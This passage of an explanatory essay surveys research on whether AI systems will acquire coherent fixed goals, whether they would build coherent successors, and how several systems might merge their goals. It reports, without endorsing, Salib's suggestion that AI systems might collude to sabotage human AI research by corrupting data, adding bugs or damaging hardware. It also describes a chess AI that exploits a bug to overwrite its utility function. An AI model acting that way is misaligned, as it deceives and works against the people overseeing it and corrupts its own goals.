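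This gives a system a reason to change its values, but the change could be much smaller than replacing them. Another commenter suggested adding an exception whenever two rules conflict, as chess experts do when their rules of thumb become more detailed and harder to put into words. A system that did this would fill its gaps one at a time and end up with more complicated values than it started with. Systematization fills them all at once, but it can overturn preferences that were already clear. Ngo gives the example of someone who values honesty for its own sake, becomes a utilitarian, and starts lying whenever it is useful. A completion would keep every existing preference. So the need to fill gaps explains why a system would extend its values, but not why it would let the extension overrule them. Overruling them takes a strong preference for simplicity, or a training process that favours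 simplicity whatever the system prefers.

### The pill

In *Contra "Strong Coherence"*, the pseudonymous writer DragonGod argues that it is unnatural for intelligent systems to maximise one fixed utility function. The argument starts from the claim that nobody knows how to write a highly capable system by hand. Programmers can give an algorithm a permanent goal in a simple virtual world, but capable systems come from search processes such as gradient descent and natural selection, which preserve whatever ways of thinking worked well in the past. Evolution selected mammals for spreading their genes, but they came to value play, friendship, love and safety.

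Second, a system with malleable values wouldn't rewrite itself to have one permanent goal. DragonGod asks whether readers would take a pill that turned them into maximisers of expected utility, and would "most emphatically" refuse it. Human values are complicated and easy to damage, so the pill would destroy most of what the person taking it cared about. (A system that refused the pill might still build a separate agent with a fixed goal, which requires a different argument.)

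One commenter asked about smaller pills. DragonGod wouldn't take one that only increased coherence, but would take one that weakened a desire that interfered with more important values. The commenter pointed out that the second pill would also make DragonGod more coherent, and asked where a long series of such pills would lead.

The clinics and woods show why small changes like this can be attractive. If the system changed itself to value clinics and woods equally wherever it was, it would refuse both of the trades that left it worse off. If it expects to spend equal time in the city and the countryside, it would welcome this change whichever place it was in. But removing every effect of context would bring no such gain. If more people need clinics in the city, a city clinic is a better outcome than one in an empty valley, and a single fixed utility function can assign it a higher value.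 DragonGod's refusal is therefore most convincing for a pill that installs a simple goal. A pill that installed a utility function as complicated as the person's own values would destroy much less, though it would still stop them from coming to value anything new.

A long series of small changes might not lead to any particular goal, either. The system judges each change by its current values, which earlier changes have already altered. Its values could go round in a circle, or they could reach a fixed goal that the system would have refused at the start, even though it approved of every step. So we can't infer much from its refusal of the large pill about where the small ones would lead.

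A second reply is that values compete. If some parts of a mind work consistently towards the same result while others get in each other's way, the consistent parts will achieve more and may gradually take over. DragonGod answers that shards have no fixed weights, even within a group that cooperates, because each becomes stronger or weaker as the situation changes. This is a good objection if the group has to prevail in every situation, but it may only need to prevail when the system is making long-term plans or changing itself. Someone who gets rid of the alcohol in their house in the morning is less likely to drink in the evening, even if they want to by then. Similarly, the values that are active when a system edits itself could weaken those that are inactive at the time. How much this matters depends on whether the system can edit itself, and on how often the same values are active when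 it does.

### Why have a fixed goal at all?

The blogger nostalgebraist asks a more basic question in *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?* (an AGI is an AI system with general abilities like a person's). Many writers picture an AGI as a set of skills inside a "wrapper", an outer process that has one permanent goal and decides which skills to use. Nothing inside the wrapper can change that goal. The wrapper relies on the skills to carry out tasks, so a wrapper whose goal is to make paperclips has to use a chess-playing skill to win at chess.

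People are very capable, and they don't have this structure. A person can reason that a chess move will win a game, that the game will win a tournament, and that the prize money will pay for a car to fetch milk, without having one goal that governs their whole life. Their goals change, and they often welcome the change. So nostalgebraist sees no reason to think that general intelligence needs a wrapper, and asks for examples of natural selection or gradient descent producing one. An agent that already has a permanent goal will protect it, for the same reason that Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, but this doesn't explain how the agent got the goal. Whether general intelligence needs a wrapper matters because a system without one might be uncertain about morality and open to persuasion, as people are.

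Rob Bensinger, replying to *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?*, compares a system with changing goals to a group of agents fighting over the same resources. His example is Alice, who becomes a werewolf at every full moon. If human Alice keeps turning a switch on and werewolf Alice keeps turning it off, both waste effort. Once human Alice is strong enough, she will want to chain up the werewolf or cure herself. Or the two could agree to become a single agent pursuing a compromise between their goals. Each would prefer a permanent goal to endless conflict, though they disagree about what it should be.

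This explains how a permanent goal could develop without anyone putting it there. The explanation works best when the goals clearly conflict and each version of the agent can plan ahead and bind the other. Most changes in what people want are milder. Someone who gives up tennis for gardening usually hasn't spent years trying to prevent the change. A later commenter on nostalgebraist's post thinks the pull towards a fixed goal is tiny, if it exists at all, compared with the influence of the data and goals that people choose for a system. Another commenter replies that any system that has large effects on the world must have taken many actions that added up. That seems right, but a system can pursue one large project for ten years and then want something else.

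Pope, who also replied, expects learned values to form something like a continuous spread of possible values that varies with the situation and changes as the system meets new situations. When its existing values give poor guidance, the system looks for a new one. Someone choosing a charity might find that "be nice" and "don't steal" don't help much, and try utilitarianism. But utilitarianism also has implications for stealing, so the person's old values can lead them to change it, limit it to choices about charity, or reject it. This negotiation between values protects the old ones much more than Ngo's account does, where a new value may reduce them to mere strategies.

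Yet Pope also thinks that sufficiently intelligent and rational values should agree on a joint policy, where no change could serve one value better without serving another worse. The system would then act as if it had a utility function. This is close to Wentworth and Lorell's argument about contracts, and it faces similar obstacles. So Pope, a leading proponent of shard theory, accepts that ideal bargaining would lead to a single utility function, and disagrees with Bensinger mainly about what happens before that point.

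A wrapper also requires a goal that can exist separately from the rest of the mind. *Ah Motiva 2* (2025) argues that human values can't be separated in this way. For example, no single piece of brain, concept or plan makes up a person's friendship. If the habits of the friendship are gone, a moment of warmth on seeing the old friend may fade without reviving the friendship. The essay leaves open whether a more cleanly designed mind would keep its values separate. If an AI system's values are as spread out as a person's, moving them into a wrapper would mean rebuilding much of the system.

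### Keeping the cycle

A system could also satisfy the axioms by keeping its cyclic choices and changing what its preferences are about. In *One path to coherence*, an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Its preferences give it no reason to break the cycle one way rather than another, so it makes them conditional. It stops caring which of A, B and C the world contains, and cares only about choosing A when offered A or B, B when offered B or C, and C when offered C or A. It makes the same choices as before, but each one now fully satisfies its preferences.

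This resembles Shah's proof that any behaviour maximises some utility function, except that here the agent actually adopts the new function. The essay suggests that this would come naturally to an AI model trained purely to predict. An ideal predictor can continue a story in which someone makes or loses a fortune, and has no preference between the two outcomes. Its output depends only on what the story so far makes likely. A model close to this ideal already has a huge number of conditional habits, and one more would fit in easily, whereas a new preference about the world might conflict with many of them.

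People would find this much harder, because their preferences about the world depend on one another. Someone with a cyclic preference among three jobs also cares about where they live and how much they earn. To turn the job preference into a rule about responses, they might have to do the same with their preferences about location and income, and they would probably not approve of the result.

Conditional preferences don't stop the losses either, even if the agent no longer minds them. According to the essay, such agents will therefore probably lose out to agents that remove their cycles in ways that save resources. If the stated outcomes are the final uses of the land and factories, the system's preferences over those uses are also no more coherent than before.

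### A model of agents that choose their preferences

*A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues, 2021) presents a formal economic model of agents that deliberately change their own values by choosing the worldview through which they judge their experiences. A pure worldview gives each action a number, and a mixed worldview is a weighted average of pure ones. In each period, the agent takes the action that its current worldview rates highest and also chooses its worldview for the next period. Because the agent has a utility function at every moment, the model covers changing values but not cyclic or incomplete preferences.

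A single number, λ, determines how the agent judges the future. If U(α, x) is the value of action x according to worldview α, and the agent now has worldview α but expects to have worldview β when it takes action x, it values that future period at

(1 − λ) × U(β, x) + λ × U(α, x)

and gives less weight to periods further away. An agent with a low λ has a flexible mindset and cares mostly about how satisfied it will be by its future standards. An agent with a high λ cares mostly about its present ones. It can't bind its later selves, so a new worldview may make it happier while leading it to do things that it now dislikes.

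Bernheim and colleagues found that, with two worldviews and two actions, the agent ends up with a pure worldview, either at once or step by step. The change is gradual when one worldview makes everything more enjoyable but would lead the agent to switch actions. They prove that the agent then moves only part of the way towards that worldview, which delays the switch, and that its next self does the same. The agent can keep taking the same action through most of these changes and switch only at the end.

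They also conjectured that agents with inflexible mindsets would end up with pure worldviews more generally. Liu (2026), in *Persistent mixed worldviews in the theory of chosen preferences*, disproved this with an example of two worldviews and three actions. We can apply its numbers to the land:

| | Keep it as parkland | Cover it with hospitals | Cover it with forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital worldview | 0 | 1 | −3 |
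| Forest worldview | 0 | −3 | 1 |
| Equal mix of the two | 0 | −1 | −1 |

An agent with the equal mix keeps the parkland. If it adopted the hospital worldview, it would build hospitals, which are worth 1 under that worldview but −1 under its present one. It therefore values the change at (1 − λ) × 1 + λ × (−1) = 1 − 2λ per period, compared with 0 for parkland. Adopting the forest worldview has the same value. If λ is below 1/2, the agent adopts one of the pure worldviews in the next period and keeps it. If λ is above 1/2, it keeps the parkland forever and its worldview stays mixed, with a weight between 1/4 and 3/4 on hospitals.

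A small difference at the start can change this outcome. Suppose λ is 2/3 and the agent begins with a weight of 0.7 on the hospital worldview. It rates hospitals at 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−3) = −0.2, so it initially prefers parkland. But it values becoming a pure hospital-lover at 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × (−0.2) = 0.2 per period, so it changes its values and builds hospitals everywhere.

Liu's example depends on both worldviews giving parkland exactly the same value. Suppose instead that for each action the agent might take, one pure worldview gives it a higher value than all the others do. Liu proves that the agent then always approaches a single pure worldview, as long as it gives some weight to both its present and future standards. The proof assumes that the agent has a consistent long-run strategy of the kind the model describes, which isn't guaranteed. Exact ties are probably rare in practice, so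 the result supports the idea that agents free to choose their values will often settle on something simple.

But an agent that keeps the equal mix forever also has one fixed utility function, which combines the two worldviews, so an agent doesn't have to settle on a pure worldview to be coherent. The result also assumes that the agent cares how satisfied its future self will be, which makes more sense for people than for AI systems. People may change how they see things because they expect to be happier that way, but an AI system might give no weight to its future satisfaction. In that case λ is 1, and the system judges everything by its present worldview and has no reason to adopt another. Nobody knows what value of λ, if any, would describe a trained AI system.

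If the model is right, changes in values may also be hard to see from outside. When the two worldviews differ very slightly about parkland, Liu shows that the agent eventually approaches a pure worldview but is very likely to keep choosing parkland for a long time first. The smaller the difference, the longer this can last. Someone who watched only how the system used the land might see no change for years while its values moved steadily towards hospitals.

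## Why might a system build a separate coherent agent, and could it trust the result?

A system that refused DragonGod's pill could still build a separate agent with a fixed goal. DragonGod's follow-up essay, *Is “Strong Coherence” Anti-Natural?*, suggests a similar argument might count against this, since the system would judge the separate agent by the same complicated values. But building has an appeal that taking the pill doesn't, because the system itself can stay as it is.

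### The case for building

The argument for building a separate agent starts with unused resources. Suppose the system with the land and factories also gains control of deserts, the sea floor and eventually matter and energy beyond Earth. Repeating its cycle on this scale would waste a lot. An agent that searched for the best use of these resources would get much more out of them. Such a search needs a goal that can rank any two plans, so the system has a practical reason to work out coherent preferences, just as it has to acquire tools.

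A system without coherent preferences can build a successor that has them, while its own preferences keep changing. People who predict that incoherent systems won't make themselves coherent could then be right, but a coherent successor would still control the resources.

Efficiency can give a system a reason to seek a goal before it has a full ranking of outcomes. Someone might object that it can't call a search efficient without a goal to measure the results against, but it needs only some preferences to recognise waste. For example, it may prefer hospitals, forest and telescopes to bare desert, even though it ranks those three in a circle. That is enough to make it want something better than desert, and it might look for a more exact goal as a result.

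### Goals that survive a strong search

The successor's goal has to be very exact because a measure stops being a good measure when people make it their target (Goodhart's law). Suppose the builder cares about people's health and tells its successor to maximise the number of hospital beds. Building a few extra hospitals will probably help. But if the successor covers a continent with beds and employs no doctors, it will score much better without improving anyone's health.

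The harm a flawed measure does depends on how hard the successor searches. Suppose the successor scores some random plans and carries out the one with the highest score. Nearly every score equals the plan's true value to the builder, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. But one plan in 10,000 is worth nothing and scores 1,000 because of a mistake in the scoring.

| Plans considered | Chance of choosing a worthless plan | Average true value |
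|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 91 |
| 100 | 1% | 98 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 90 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 37 |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 0 |

The scoring rule is the same in every row, but it works well for a successor that considers a hundred plans and is useless to one that considers a hundred thousand. A builder that wants the benefits of a successor with a very strong search therefore needs to give it a goal with almost no exploitable mistakes.

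The builder could also settle for a weaker search. A quantilizer is an agent that picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of its options instead of always taking the top one. If the successor picks from the top 1% of plans, only about one in a hundred of those will be worthless, and the average true value will be about 98.5 however many plans there are. A perfect scoring rule and an unlimited search would get 100, so the builder loses only about 1.5 points in this example. The AI safety researcher Abram Demski regards this kind of soft optimisation as an important safety tool in his 2024 project description, *Seeking Collaborators*.

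The quantilizer loses more if most of the possible value is in very rare plans. Suppose one plan in a million is worth 10,000. The quantilizer would choose it only about once in 10,000 attempts, while an agent that took the best of many millions of plans would almost always find it. The case for strong optimisation is most convincing when the best plans are this rare, but that is also when the builder will find it hardest to tell whether an extraordinary score is real.

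### What would the builder ask for?

Some incoherent systems would have no preferences about the desert. Grace's house-tidying system of if-then rules has none, and an AI agent asked to speed up a piece of code may have no further preferences once the code is fast. Idle resources give a system a reason to act only if it has preferences about the world that extend beyond its current task.

Even a system that dislikes waste has simpler options. It could toss a coin and plant a forest, which it prefers to desert, without building anything that ranks all possible plans. Or it could leave the desert alone until it has thought more. Waiting does little harm if the desert will still be there next year, but the system could lose its chance to use the land if someone else is about to take it. So the pressure to build an agent quickly probably comes more from rivals than from a dislike of waste.

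The builder also has to state a goal that it would endorse. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Demski and Scott Garrabrant, points out that an agent may not fully understand itself or its own goals. But a builder with the hospital-forest-telescope cycle could understand itself perfectly and still be unable to settle on a goal. Of the six possible rankings, three agree with two of its preferences and three agree with only one. It might rule out the rankings that agree with only one, but it has no basis for choosing among the other three. With a thousand outcomes and many overlapping cycles, even finding the rankings that agree with as many of its preferences as possible could take an enormous amount of computation.

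A builder whose preferences have gaps but are otherwise coherent is better off, because it could fill those gaps in any coherent way when it builds a successor, without giving up a preference it already has. If its values shift with context, it could include the context in the successor's goal, for example by specifying that a clinic is worth more in a crowded city.

### Fixed rules and changing inhabitants

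A commenter on *Is “Strong Coherence” Anti-Natural?* proposes a division of roles that might avoid the problem. Agents with fixed goals would run the physical infrastructure and act like laws of nature, using matter and energy as efficiently as possible to support many separate worlds. Beings with malleable values would live in those worlds, and each world's laws would determine which disasters the infrastructure prevents and how else it may intervene. The arrangement would be valuable because of these inhabitants, who wouldn't need to be good at optimising anything, and the fixed-goal agents would serve as their tools.

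The system with the land might build a successor that supplied power, prevented fires and stopped anyone from clearing inhabited land. The original system could then weigh its conflicting preferences about hospitals and telescopes within those limits.

The fixed goal could refer to whatever the inhabitants eventually value instead of listing their values, much as a thermostat follows a fixed rule for matching whatever temperature someone sets. The commenter's version would refer to a balance between the values people develop across a huge number of civilisations with different laws.

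Goodhart's law applies here as well. A successor whose goal is to give the inhabitants what they come to value has a reason to make them value things that are easy to provide. People who want only forest are easier to satisfy than people who want forest, hospitals and good arguments. The goal would need to specify which influences on people's values are acceptable, and a builder that can't settle its own values may not be able to decide which ones are.

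The commenter warns that a system with malleable values might build a strong agent with a fixed goal even if doing so is a terrible idea. A disorganised society could build such agents even if they destroyed everything it valued. The same could happen inside a single system if the values that would count against building are inactive when it starts. Staying as it is won't protect the builder either, because its values won't have much effect if the successor controls the land and has no use for the builder.

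### The builder's own alignment problem

A builder that has settled on a goal still has to give its successor that goal. Peter Salib, a law professor, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that this problem should make a capable AI system hesitate to build one. People usually fear powerful AI for three reasons: a system can be very capable whatever its goals are, almost any goal gives it a reason to seek power and resources, and it is hard to give a system the goal you intend. Salib argues that these reasons apply just as well when the builder is itself an AI.

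A paperclip-making AI might try to solve the problem by giving its successor a copy of the formula that scored it in training. But if the formula counts only the paperclips that a system makes itself, the successor will try to use all the steel for its own paperclips, and the builder will have created a stronger competitor. Salib expects most formulas to work like this, because a system wouldn't learn much if it got rewards for paperclips that others made. Even exact copies of a system could become rivals for this reason.

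The two systems could instead share a single score, but the builder may not pursue it. In goal misgeneralization, a system learns to pursue something that accompanied its rewards during training. Salib describes an AI that researchers rewarded for opening locked chests. There were always more chests than keys during training, so it learned to collect every key. When the researchers then provided twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys, although half of them were useless.

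In the same way, the paperclip AI might have come to value bending metal. It trains its successor with the same scores, but the successor discovers that casting paperclips is faster and comes to value that instead. The successor makes more paperclips, but the builder would see the result as a disaster. The builder can't simply copy its preference for bending into the successor, because that preference is spread across billions of numbers that nobody knows how to interpret fully.

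Some critics thought that an AI could avoid this by improving itself instead of building something separate. Salib replies that the improved version might also have different goals, and if it did, it would want to keep them, so it wouldn't change itself back. Salib sees faster hardware as a safer kind of improvement, but suspects that a large increase in speed could also change what a system cares about.

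Salib then asks in what order an AI would acquire three abilities: seeing this danger, building a stronger AI, and giving that AI the right goals. Most people can follow the argument that AI is dangerous, only a few can improve on the most advanced AI, and nobody has solved alignment. If the order of difficulty is the same for AI systems, they will understand the danger before they can build stronger successors, and they will be able to build those successors before they can control them. Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off for a while at roughly human ability, at least if the AI systems get to decide.

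The argument seems strong for a system with clear goals, but incoherence complicates it. If a builder has cyclic preferences, as in Bales's example, any coherent successor will differ from it on at least one preference. That seems like another reason to hesitate to build one. But Salib's paperclip AI hesitates because it can compare the future it wants with the one it would get. A system whose values depend on context may not make that comparison, or may make it and later forget it.

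### Builders that go ahead

Suppose 99 out of 100 AI systems refuse to build a stronger successor because it might not share their goals. The hundredth doesn't care, or wrongly believes that its successor will share its goals, so it goes ahead. The caution of the other 99 then has little effect on the outcome. If each of 100 systems had an independent 1% chance of going ahead, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did.

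The first systems to build successors may also have unusually simple goals. It is easier to check whether a successor shares a simple goal than one as complicated as a person's, so these systems have less reason to wait. And if a model objects to working on its replacement, its developer can retrain it until it stops objecting. AI models already help build the models that replace them, and there is little sign that their own reluctance is slowing this down.

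Almost any agent with a lasting goal wants its successor to pursue that goal, so such agents should rarely build successors carelessly. This reasoning doesn't cover a system that cares only about finishing its current task. If someone asks such a system to train a better model, it may have no reason to care what goals the new model pursues beyond what the task requires.

Salib's own answer is that AI systems could cooperate to hold back. They might be able to show one another their code, and an AI that faces an exact copy of itself can work out what the copy will do. If the 100 systems in the calculation above are copies that all decide the same way, the chance that any of them goes ahead is 1%, not 63%. The first systems able to build stronger successors might also be few, which would make agreement easier.

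People might still build the stronger AI themselves. Salib suggests that the AI systems could secretly sabotage human research by corrupting data, adding bugs or damaging hardware. That might prevent a dangerous successor, but the AI systems would already be deceiving people and working against them. Systems that feared being replaced might even try to take control sooner.

Salib's argument gives a good reason to expect some delay in building successors. It gives much less reason to expect that nobody will build one, because cautious systems change the final outcome only if they can also stop everyone else from building. The delay could also end when an AI learns how to pass on its goals. Whether it then builds a successor depends on whether it wants the successor to share those goals and can check that it does.

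### Which agents pass on their goals?

As *Embedded Agency* puts it, an agent's future self is another part of its environment, so changing itself and building a successor raise much the same questions about trust. Omohundro argued that an agent would protect its goals from change, because a future self with the same goals is more likely to achieve them. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when this is true.

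In their model, every action has two parts. One affects the world, and the other sets the agent's utility function, or its whole way of choosing, for the next step. The agent can make any such change at any time. In one example, a chess-playing AI rewarded for winning finds a bug in its text interface. The bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always gives the maximum score.

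Suppose the AI wins 60% of its games, and would stop trying and win none if it used the command. There are three ways it might judge the choice:

| How the AI judges the future | Using the command | Playing on |
|---|---|---|
| By the utility function it will have then | 1 | 0.6 |
| By its present utility function, wrongly expecting to play as before | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| By its present utility function, correctly expecting to stop trying | 0 | 0.6 |

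The first AI uses the command. The second is indifferent, so it might use the command by accident. Only the third has a reason to refuse. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless only for agents of the third kind, which foresee the effects of a change and judge them by their present utility function. By "harmless" they mean harmless to the agent's original goal, which may itself be dangerous to people.

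Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already shown that an agent of this kind would not choose to change its utility function if it changed itself only when it expected a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues prove the stronger result that essentially every optimal way for the third agent to behave preserves its goals. That agent can still make changes that don't affect its choices much, such as speeding up its calculations. The proof assumes that the environment doesn't respond to the changes themselves, so it wouldn't cover a case in which someone offers the agent a billion paperclips to stop wanting paperclips.

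The three agents also fit the model of chosen preferences from Bernheim and colleagues. The chess AI that judges by its future standards has a λ of 0, and the one that foresees the change and refuses it has a λ of 1. A fixed utility function is therefore stable only for an agent that already judges the future entirely by its present standards.

### Trust by proof

A system may want a successor with the same goal, but it is harder for the system to know that it has built one. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied builders that demand a mathematical proof before trusting a successor. They called these builders tiling agents because each can build a similar agent, which builds another, like repeating tiles on a floor.

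Suppose a builder acts only when it can prove, using a fixed set of logical rules T, that its action won't harm a rare beetle. It wants to build a successor with the same rules and policy. The successor will do only what it has proved safe, so if everything T proves is true, the successor will never harm the beetle. But the builder can't use T to prove that everything T proves is true.

The obstacle is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. Take any claim P, and suppose T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true". Löb showed that T can then prove P itself:

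1. Logicians can construct a sentence S that refers to itself and means "if T proves S, then P is true".
2. Suppose T proves S. T can check that proof, so it also proves that it proves S. Putting this together with S gives a proof of P.
3. So if T proves S, it also proves P. We assumed that if T proves P, then P is true. Therefore, if T proves S, P is true.
4. The conclusion of step 3 is just S. We reached it using only T's rules and the assumption, which T can prove, so T proves S.
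5. By step 3, P is true, and T has proved it.

This holds for any P. If T could prove that its own proofs are reliable for every claim, it could prove that 0 equals 1, and the builder could "prove" any action safe. A builder with consistent rules therefore can't use them to show that those rules are reliable in general. LessWrong's reference page *Tiling Agents* calls this failure of trust the Löbian obstacle.

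The builder can avoid this problem by using stronger rules than its successor. If it adds the principle "anything T proves is true" to T, it can trust a successor that uses plain T. But that successor must then give its own successor even weaker rules. A builder that starts with fifty extra principles of this kind can justify fifty generations, each able to prove slightly less than the last.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to avoid the decline in proving power. According to Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), each allows an infinite sequence of agents in which every agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a chosen level. Weaver also suggests a simpler precaution, in which the successor only gives advice and the builder keeps control of actions. This makes the successor easier to trust, but it gives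 up much of the benefit of delegation because the builder has to stay involved in every action.

Another approach is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that many standard logics of knowledge and belief, including ones used in game theory and computer science, become inconsistent when they can express self-referring sentences like S. It proposes two logics that avoid the problem and still give a reasonable account of what a person knows and believes.

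Real AI systems may never work like this. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that AI started to succeed when researchers moved from logic to statistical learning. An agent that proves things about the world also has to assume some starting probabilities about it, so Hibbard thinks its proofs are no more reliable than a statistical calculation. This seems right for the beetle, since a flawless proof won't protect it if the builder was wrong about where it lives.

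### Trusting something smarter

A builder usually wants a successor that can do things the builder can't, so it can't predict everything the successor will do. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares called reasoning about such a successor Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. The programmers of a strong chess computer can't predict its moves, because otherwise they could play as well as it does. But they can still expect it to win, because they know how it chooses its moves.

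Proofs have an advantage here because a builder can reason about every action its successor might prove safe without knowing which one it will choose. The usual expected utility calculation requires predicting what the successor will do. Fallenstein and Soares saw this as a reason to study proof-based agents even if nobody ever builds one.

Too much trust can also be a problem. Suppose an agent has to make sure that someone eventually presses a button, and it doesn't matter when. The agent can leave the job to its successor, which it trusts to make sure of the same thing. If the successor and every agent after it reason the same way, nobody ever presses the button, even though each agent has a good argument that someone will.

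Demski has since given up on the proof-based approach. In *Seeking Collaborators*, he argues that probabilistic results can be strong enough and require less suspicious solutions, and that showing a whole system is safe is better than demanding a proof for every action. Researchers have used devices called reflective oracles to let agents that reason with probabilities form beliefs about themselves. But a reflective oracle can give the result of any computation in advance, including the agent's own. An agent that had one could foresee everything its successor would do, so the hard part of Vingean reflection would disappear.

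Demski's current work uses logical induction, a more realistic theory of reasoning with limited computing power. It treats a reasoner's probabilities for mathematical claims like market prices, and requires that no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited profits from a limited stake. Researchers have proved a limited tiling result for agents that reason this way, and Demski hopes to improve on it.

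This remains a small field. Demski wrote in 2024 that he knew of nobody else from the earlier work on tiling who was still doing it. He trained four people in 2025, and two of them co-wrote a paper called *Understanding Trust*, according to his *Understanding Trust Project Update* of January 2026. His MATS research profile, *Abram Demski*, describes his current question as when a logical inductor representing the progress of human science and philosophy should trust one representing the progress of AI.

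### Builders without a utility function

Demski expects the logical induction results to apply mainly to AI systems whose values are "entirely pinned down in a strong sense". Everitt and colleagues start with an agent that has a utility function. So the clearest results about trust apply to builders that are already coherent, which leaves open what they imply for a builder that isn't.

Suppose a builder with malleable values wants forest on Mondays and hospitals on Tuesdays, and has a utility function on each day. If it judges the future by its present standards, it will want a successor with Monday's utility function on Monday and one with Tuesday's on Tuesday. On Monday it can foresee that it will soon build a successor that permanently pursues hospitals, so it should build one for forest first. This reason to build doesn't depend on there being idle land. A successor with whichever values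 the builder has when it first becomes able to build could then control the resources permanently.

A system wouldn't have this incentive if it respected its future standards, or if it could make a binding compromise between its Monday and Tuesday values, like the one between the two sides of Bensinger's werewolf.

A builder with gaps in its preferences can still judge whether to trust a successor by asking whether it would ever choose an option that the builder ranks below another available one. Any successor that follows a completion of the builder's preferences, meaning a full ranking that fills the gaps and keeps the existing preferences, passes this test. The test doesn't work for a builder whose preferences form a cycle over a hospital, a forest and a telescope. When all three are available, whichever one the successor chooses, the builder prefers one of the others.

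The older work on tiling is useful here because Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agents aren't utility maximisers, as *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* points out. Each agent needs only a condition that its own actions must satisfy and that it wants later agents to satisfy too. A builder with cyclic preferences might have many such conditions. It could require that no successor ever harm the beetle or build the toxic waste dump, and ask for evidence that these rules would hold through every later round of building.

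Demski is trying to extend the theory in a similar direction. Existing models of an AI that learns what people want usually assume that the people already know. Demski wants to describe AI systems that can serve people who are unsure of their own values, and eventually to develop a general account of trust that assumes very little about a builder's beliefs, values or way of deciding. If this works, a builder might be able to trust a successor to help it work out what it wants, without first writing down a finished goal. For now, the builder with cyclic preferences could perhaps find a successor it trusts to leave the beetle alone, but it still couldn't tell that successor whether to build the hospital, plant the forest or install the telescope.

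## What happens when several systems build one successor?

Suppose one AI system controls half of the land and factories and wants hospitals, while another controls the other half and wants forest. Each guards its border, runs its own power stations and keeps some land in reserve in case the other attacks. If they handed everything to one successor, it would have no border between them to guard and could use more of the resources for hospitals and forest. Neither system would agree unless the successor's goals took account of that system's preferences.

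The best-known result about combining goals in this way comes from the economist Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. It has four assumptions:

- Each member's preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, so each member has a utility function.
- The group's preferences satisfy the axioms too.
- If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.
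- The members and the group all use the same probabilities.

The group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, plus a constant:

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + c

If the group also prefers one option to another whenever some member prefers it and no member objects, the weights can all be positive.

The result depends mostly on the third assumption, which means that the group's rating of a lottery can depend only on the expected utility that each member gets from it. If a fair coin decides between two lotteries, each member's expected utility is halfway between the expected utilities of the two lotteries, and so is the group's. If the coin is biased, each lottery counts in proportion to its probability, for the members and the group alike. Only a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities, plus a constant, behaves like this. Harsanyi's own proof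 contained a mistake, according to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), but others have since proved the theorem in several ways. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) adds that if a group only roughly respects its members' unanimous preferences, its utility is still roughly a weighted sum of theirs.

Suppose two parties share 100 units of land, and each has a utility equal to the square root of its share. If the first party has weight w and gets x units, the joint agent maximises

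w√x + (1 − w)√(100 − x)

The best division gives each party land in proportion to the square of its weight. With equal weights, each party gets 50 units. With weights of two thirds and one third, they get 80 and 20 units, because squaring the 2 to 1 ratio of the weights gives 4 to 1.

The first assumption is a problem for builders that aren't coherent yet. Gaps in their preferences are manageable, because we can treat a builder with gaps as a committee of coherent agents, as Wentworth did. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) studies groups whose members have such gaps and still combines their preferences with weighted sums. Cycles are harder to handle. If two builders both prefer hospitals to forest, forest to telescopes, and telescopes to hospitals, a successor that respects everything they agree on must have the same cycle, so they can build a coherent successor only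 by overruling a preference they share.

### Where the weights come from

The theorem does not determine the weights. A weight doesn't mean much by itself, because we can double all of one party's utility numbers and halve its weight without changing anything the joint agent does. In practice, the parties would negotiate the weights, so the weights would depend on what each party could do if the talks failed.

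John Nash's bargaining rule, from 1950, is one way to work this out. We take each party's gain in utility over its fallback, multiply the two gains, and choose the division with the largest product. Here is what the rule gives for the 100 units with two different fallbacks:

| What each party keeps if talks fail | Agreed division | Weights that give the same division |
|---|---|---|
| 25 and 25 | 50 and 50 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
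| 25 and 4 | 64 and 36 | 4/7 and 3/7 |

In the second row, the first party's utility rises from 5 to 8 and the second's from 2 to 6, so the product of their gains is 3 × 4 = 12. An equal split would give a product of about 10.5. The two rows could describe the same parties before and after the first acquires a weapon that could ruin most of the other's land. The first party gains 14 units from having the weapon, even if it never fires it. The final agent maximises a weighted sum in both cases, so its coherence is no evidence that the deal was fair.

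Some AI researchers cite Harsanyi's theorem to argue that an AI system serving many people should maximise a weighted sum of their utilities. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* replies that other rules may often work better in practice, even for someone who accepts the weighted sum as an ideal.

### When the builders disagree about the facts

If the builders have different beliefs, the best deal for them may include a bet. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives an example in which Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Neither cares what colour it is, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot gives all of a red cake to Alice and all of a green one to Bob, each of them expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, which is more than the 20 they would get by sharing.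 No robot that gives fixed weights to Alice's and Bob's utilities would do this. If both weights are between 1/3 and 2/3, it always cuts the cake in half, and if they are outside that range, it always gives the whole cake to the same person.

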